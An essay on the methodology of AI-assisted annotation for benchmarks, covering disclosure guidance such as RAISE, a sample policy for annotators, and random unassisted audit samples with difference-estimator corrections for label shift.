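A benchmark label made with hidden assistance is worse than one made with logged assistance, because nobody knows which model influenced it. Permitting assistance leads annotators to disclose some of the use they would otherwise hide, but it probably also increases total use. A ban is therefore most practical for a small set of items that annotators can label under supervision.

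### What official guidance asks for

The main guidance on AI in systematic reviews is RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis). Four organisations that publish such reviews back it: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Their joint *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows AI if reviewers can show that it will not compromise the rigour of the review. It requires human oversight and holds the reviewers accountable for the result. For Cochrane's rapid reviews, *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* also rules out fully automating any step.

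Under the joint statement, reviewers should declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", including in data extraction. They should therefore declare a tool even when it only makes suggestions and people make every decision. They generally need not declare help with spelling or grammar. For each tool they declare, they should report its name, version and dates of use, what they used it for, the evidence that it suits the task, and its limitations. Where practical, they should also publish their prompts and the outputs.

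An updated reporting template also covers how people oversaw the tool, including whether they reviewed, verified or overrode its output. Thomas and Hair presented the template in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* at a webinar in April 2026, part of the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026). Reviewing, verifying and overriding all start from existing output, so a team could fill in the template truthfully after approving every suggestion. Teams using the template for gold labels should also report whether annotators recorded their own answers before seeing the tool's output.

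Thomas and Hair also distinguish verification (checking a tool's outputs) from validation (testing whether the tool works well enough for the review at hand). They ask for validation when AI extracts data, and a pilot comparison can help provide it. But they note that reviewers have not agreed on how well a tool must perform.

Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, list reasons to consider not using a tool, including that nobody can monitor or audit its outputs and that its terms let the provider train models on uploaded content without an opt-out. The second reason is especially serious for a benchmark, because an annotator who pastes in draft labels could put the test's answers into a future model's training data.

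Checklists for AI papers can be much less specific. The one completed for *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, covers language models only if they are an "important, original, or non-standard component of the core methods". The paper disclosed that models had drafted case descriptions and provisional labels. A team whose experts used a model only to check their drafts could reasonably consider this use minor and standard and leave it out.

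### A model policy

The clause on excluded models is the hardest to write. Excluding only the assistant is not enough, because a benchmark usually outlasts the models used to build it, and their successors may share their tendencies. A project cannot realistically bar a company's models for good, but it can restrict their scoring to items that people labelled without assistance.

It also matters whether all the experts use the same assistant. With a single assistant, the list of excluded models is short, but everyone sees the same mistakes. If the experts choose their own, their suggestions will overlap less, but the project may have few unaffected models left to test. Chamoun and colleagues describe their pilot's assistants only as "different LLMs", so a reader can't tell from this whether any of them resembled the models in the test. An open model run on the project's own computers is a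 good compromise if it is capable enough, since its version stays fixed and the drafts stay private.

The following policy would suit a benchmark for which experts write a long record about each paper.

1. **Permitted uses.** After saving a complete draft, annotators may ask the assistant to explain a passage, look for missing or unnecessary items, and correct the wording of reasons they have already written.
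2. **Prohibited uses.** Annotators may not ask any model for a label or a list before saving their draft. Adjudicators and people who label the audit sample may not use a model at all.
3. **Evidence.** Annotators select a passage from the paper for every label. A statement by the assistant does not count as evidence.
4. **Changes.** Annotators give a reason, based on the paper, for every change they make after consulting the assistant.
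5. **Free choice.** Nobody has to use the assistant, and the project sets deadlines and pay for unassisted work.
6. **Excluded models.** The project names one assistant and its version before annotation starts. It scores that model, and others from the same developer, only on labels made without assistance.
7. **Logs.** The software saves the draft, prompts, outputs, changes and times. Annotators who use another model report it without penalty, and someone else labels the item again.
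8. **Privacy.** The assistant's provider may not train on anything the annotators enter.
9. **Disclosure.** The published dataset marks every assisted label. The accompanying paper names the assistant and the dates of use, describes the order of work, and reports how often annotators consulted the assistant and how often they then changed a label.

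## Checking and correcting with a sample labelled without assistance

A pilot measures label shift only for the annotators, model and papers it included, and all of these can change over months of annotation. A project can keep measuring the shift with an audit sample, a random part of the dataset that experts also label without assistance. The project can also use this sample to correct a score that the assisted labels have distorted.

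### Why a pilot goes out of date

An annotator who finds hardly any errors may go from checking every suggestion in the first week to checking few by the tenth. The provider may replace the assistant with a version that makes different mistakes. The papers may also get harder if the project starts with well-known work and moves on to subfields the experts know less well. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted people's success with suggestions better than demographic factors did, so replacing one expert in a team of five could also change the average shift.

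Annotators can become less careful about checking when the assistant improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models an annotator who decides how much effort to put into checking and whose pay depends on accuracy. Checking improves accuracy only when the assistant is wrong, so if pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, sustaining a given level of effort takes an expected payment of at least C/p, where p is the assistant's error rate and C depends on the effort. When p falls from 10% to 1%, the minimum rises tenfold. The result is theoretical, and experts who care about a dataset may keep checking whatever they earn. But a project that upgrades its assistant shouldn't assume that people will catch the same share of errors as in the pilot.

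Yin and colleagues propose planting wrong suggestions on a small share of items and paying a bonus to annotators who correct them. This gives annotators a reason to stay alert and shows how many of the planted errors they catch. An audit sample measures how they would have labelled the other items without assistance, which the planted errors don't show.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

An audit has four steps.

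1. Before annotation starts, a program draws items at random and stores each item's chance of selection.
2. Annotators label the whole dataset under the normal rules, without knowing which items are in the sample. If they knew, they might check those items more carefully than the rest.
3. Experts who have seen no model output about the sampled items label them under the same guidelines. They do this throughout the project, so that a gradual change in how everyone reads the guidelines doesn't look like an effect of assistance.
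4. The project compares the two labels for each sampled item and scores every tested model against both.

For 60 dependency lists, the third step takes 45 to 60 hours of expert time.

The sample needs to be selected at random. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert relabelled a subset that focused on disagreements between people and models. Such a subset can't measure label shift across a dataset because, as in discrepant analysis, items on which people and models already agree go unchecked.

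If a team checks the results after every batch and stops auditing once they seem reassuring, an ordinary 95% confidence interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops confidence intervals for averages, and these intervals remain valid no matter when the auditing stops.

### Telling a shift from ordinary disagreement

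An audit needs a second unassisted label on at least some items to measure how often experts disagree without a model. Suppose the assisted and unassisted labels differ on 18 of 60 citations, or 30%. A second unassisted expert then labels 30 of the same citations and differs from the first on 8, or 27%. The unassisted experts disagree with each other nearly as often, so most of the 30% may have nothing to do with assistance.

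Even if the 18 differences between assisted and unassisted labels are no more than ordinary disagreement would produce, their total can miss a shift towards the assistant's answers. Ordinary disagreement should move labels towards those answers about as often as away from them. If the assisted label matches the assistant's answer in 13 of the 18 cases and the unassisted label matches it in only 3, the assisted labels lean towards the assistant.

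*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) also uses human disagreement as a baseline. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether a model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the omitted annotator does. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. A project could test an assisted annotator in place of the model. Passing would suggest that assisted labels are about as good as unassisted ones, but a benchmark that uses them could still favour the model that assisted.

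Two unassisted experts can also agree on a wrong label. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated datasets of 50,000 items in which two fallible people labelled a random 10%. They estimated a regression coefficient whose true value was 1. Corrections that treated the pair's majority label as the truth gave estimates far too low, and none of their 95% intervals contained the true value. A majority vote didn't help because both people tended to make mistakes on the same hard items.

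Their remedy is to have an adjudicator review a random subset of the audit sample that oversamples disagreements between the two people but always includes some agreements. In their simulations, auditing 10% to 20% of items and adjudicating 10% to 25% of the audited items worked well. These rates don't suit a small benchmark, because in a dataset of 262 items the lower rates would give 26 audited items and about 3 adjudicated ones.

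### Correcting a model's score

Suppose a benchmark has 262 dependency lists, the same number as SciPaths, and a tested model's average score on the assisted lists is 0.70. The project wants to know what the score would have been if experts had made every list without assistance. For any set of items,

mean unassisted score = mean assisted score + mean (unassisted score − assisted score)

The project knows the mean assisted score for all 262 lists. It knows the difference only for the lists in the audit sample, but because the sample is random, the average difference there is an unbiased estimate of the average difference overall. If the audit covers 60 lists and the model scores 0.08 lower on average against the unassisted versions,

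corrected score = 0.70 + (−0.08) = 0.62

Using the 60 unassisted lists alone would ignore the information from the other 202. Suppose the audit sample happens to contain easy papers, so that the model scores 0.74 against the sample's assisted lists and 0.66 against its unassisted ones. The correction still lowers the 0.66 to 0.62, because the model's assisted score is 0.04 higher on the sample than on the whole benchmark.

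The precision of the correction depends on how much the differences vary from list to list. If their standard deviation is 0.25 (an assumed figure), the standard error is approximately

(0.25 / √60) × √(1 − 60/262) ≈ 0.028

The second factor accounts for the audit covering 23% of the benchmark. The 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.68. If the unassisted scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error from the 60 lists alone is 0.040. Matching the precision of the corrected estimate would take about 96 unassisted lists, so the assisted labels save annotators from labelling 36 more lists without assistance, which would take 27 to 36 hours.

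These standard errors apply only to the score on these 262 lists. Developers usually treat a benchmark as a sample of a wider literature, which adds uncertainty to the estimates from both methods.

| | Standard error for these 262 lists | Standard error for the wider literature |
|---|---|---|
| 60 unassisted lists alone | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| All assisted lists, corrected with the audit | 0.028 | 0.036 |

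The project has to calculate the correction separately for each model, because assistance usually raises the assisting model's score more than a competitor's. To compare two models, the project can apply the same formula to the gap between their scores on each list.

An audit of 60 lists would still be too small to separate models with similar scores. The margin of error for a single model's score on these lists would be 5.5 points, and narrowing it to 3 would require auditing about 132 lists, half of the benchmark.

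Any mistakes in the unassisted labels also affect the corrected score. If assistance helped experts find dependencies they would otherwise have missed, 0.62 is too low. A blinded adjudicator can check for this on some of the lists.

### The statistical methods behind the correction

Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the difference estimator. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) apply it when a machine-learning model has labelled a large dataset and people have labelled a small one. They call the average error of the model's labels the rectifier, and subtracting it from the model-based average gives the same correction as above. They also extend the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. Their basic formula for the standard error assumes that the two datasets are separate, but an audit sample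 is part of the dataset it corrects, so the calculation above includes an extra factor.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method called design-based supervised learning. The researcher chooses each document's probability π of receiving an expert label, which must be greater than zero for every document. A statistical model then predicts the expert label from the cheap label and other information. Each document gets the value

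prediction + (R/π) × (expert label − prediction)

where R is 1 if an expert labelled the document and 0 otherwise. Unaudited documents keep their predictions, while each audited document also stands in for the unaudited ones. If experts label a quarter of the documents, each difference they find counts four times. Because the researcher sets π, the method gives valid results for large samples even when the cheap labels are badly biased.

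Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, the early open language model flan-ul2 labelled 500 texts as misinformation or not, with 78% accuracy. The share of misinformation estimated from its labels was off by 9 percentage points on average. Correcting the estimate with 100 expert labels removed this bias and gave a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. The gain was smaller when the model's labels were less accurate.

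A correction can be less precise than the unassisted expert labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that the precision of the basic version depends on how much the differences between assisted and unassisted labels vary. If the two sets of scores vary equally, the correction helps only when their correlation is above 0.5. The figures assumed in the benchmark example imply a correlation of about 0.74. A refined version gives the assisted labels less weight when they are less informative, but it has to estimate that weight from the same small sample. For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues show that this version is more precise than the n unassisted labels alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.13 for an audit of 60.

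### When the cheap label comes from an assisted person

The same mathematics works if the cheap label comes from an assisted expert instead of a model. An assisted expert's label should usually be closer than a model's to an unassisted expert's, which makes the differences smaller and the correction more precise. But a model can label a million texts for each one that an expert labels, whereas an assisted dependency list may take almost as long as an unassisted one. Extra assisted lists therefore add much less precision for the money than extra model labels.

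An expert who has made an assisted list remembers it, so they can't later make a fresh unassisted one for the same contribution, as a model could. Someone else has to make the unassisted list, so the difference between the two lists partly reflects the difference between two people. If the people who label the audit sample interpret necessity more strictly than the other experts, their lists will be shorter, and the correction will count their strictness as an effect of assistance.

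A crossover, in which every expert labels some items with assistance and audits others without it, would balance out differences between experts, but the model's influence could carry over into the audit and hide part of the shift in labels. Having one expert who never uses the model do the audit prevents this, but the audit then depends on that person's habits. With only five experts, as SciPaths had, a reasonable compromise is to rotate the experts and have them do much of their audit work before they start using the model.

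### False conclusions from labelled text

Researchers often use labels to test whether two groups of documents differ, and biased labels can create a difference or hide one. If an assistant tends to mislabel dataset citations as "background" and annotators accept those labels, a study could wrongly conclude that researchers build on methods more often than on datasets.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often researchers would reach wrong conclusions if models did all the labelling. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups with both the human and the model labels. The conclusions were wrong in about 31% of cases for the best models and about half for the smallest. These figures average two error rates, one for cases where the human labels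 showed no significant difference and one for cases where they did. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the first group. In the second, they missed the difference in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

These percentages don't apply directly to assisted labels, because the strongest of these models are now several generations old and assisted experts should make fewer errors than a model working alone. The more lasting lesson is that high accuracy gives limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time.

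Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies. Adding some human labels to the models' labels without correction left the false positive rate at 30% or more. Design-based supervised learning and a related method greatly reduced that rate, but raised the false negative rate (the share of real differences missed) by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone worked best on average, though it still led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time.

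These results seem to contradict those of Egami and colleagues, whose correction was more precise than expert labels alone. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, also found that prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning usually gave better estimates than a small expert sample alone. Design-based supervised learning did better on average, but on one of the four datasets it did worse than the expert labels alone.

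The findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. Egami and colleagues and Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far an estimate was from the correct value, while Baumann and colleagues examined whether it led to the correct conclusion about statistical significance. A correction can bring an estimate closer to the truth and still leave a confidence interval too wide to establish a difference. That result is appropriate when the data are inconclusive, but it counts as a miss if the difference is real.

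The sample size needed also depends on what is being corrected. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues used at least 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable below that number. They were estimating several regression coefficients, which is harder than correcting one average. An audit of 60 lists can therefore give a useful correction for a model's mean score, but it would be a poor basis for a regression. For larger studies, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for these corrections, including the R package dsl.

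### Rare categories and individual labels

If a category makes up 2% of a 262-item benchmark, it has about five members, and a random audit of 60 items will miss all of them 27% of the time. Design-based supervised learning allows the audit to sample that category more heavily and weight the results accordingly, which would help. But the project knows the categories only from the assisted labels. If assistance has led annotators to label rare "conflict" citations as "background", sampling more items labelled "conflict" will not find them, so the audit must also include enough items labelled "background".

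Correcting an average also leaves the individual labels unchanged. In the benchmark example, the 202 lists outside the audit still include any items the assistant added and still lack any it caused experts to leave out. The corrected score therefore does not help a developer who studies a model's mistakes one by one or trains a model on the lists. The values that design-based supervised learning gives to individual documents cannot be used as scores for those documents either. If a model scores 0.8 against an audited document's assisted list and 0.6 against its unassisted list, and the assisted score serves as the prediction, the value is 0.8 + (262/60) × (0.6 − 0.8) ≈ −0.07. A negative score has no meaning for a single list, although the average of all 262 values is right.

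### Keeping the test set unassisted

Randomly assigning 60 lists to unassisted labelling only, and reporting each model's score on the assisted and unassisted subsets, takes less work than labelling those lists twice. A large gap between the two scores would reveal a problem, and readers could rely on the unassisted subset. But the gap is estimated less precisely because the subsets contain different papers. With a standard deviation of 0.35 in both subsets, the gap's standard error is 0.051, compared with 0.032 for the average difference in an audit, so a true shift of 8 points could easily go unnoticed.

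A project can avoid the correction by labelling the whole test set without assistance and allowing help only on training data. SciPaths could easily have been divided this way. Chamoun and colleagues set aside 50 of its gold pathways for developing prompts and 212 for the final test, and allowed optional assistance on both. They also released 2,444 pathways made by Gemini 3.1 Pro for training and large-scale analysis. Training Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, on these pathways raised its F1 from 0.061 to 0.101, so even labels made entirely by a model can be useful for training.

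For a benchmark of this size, an unassisted test set is probably the better choice. Auditing 60 test lists would take 45 to 60 hours, so assistance would have to save 13 to 17 minutes on each of the 212 lists to make up for the time spent on the audit. Draft-first review is unlikely to save that much. An unassisted test set also provides usable labels for every item, including rare ones, and needs no new correction when someone tests another model.

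Experts should label the test set before they use a model to help label the training set, so that its suggestions don't influence the test labels. The project should also assign papers to the two sets at random. Even then, a difference in labelling style can look like a failure of the model being tested. If the assisted training lists are longer than the unassisted test lists, a model that learns to write long lists will lose precision on the test.

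With large datasets, assistance can save more time than the audit takes. If a team labels 20,000 citations to study how a field develops, saving 20 seconds per citation saves 111 hours, while auditing 1,000 of them at two minutes each takes 33 hours. Because the study reports averages, it is enough to correct the averages.
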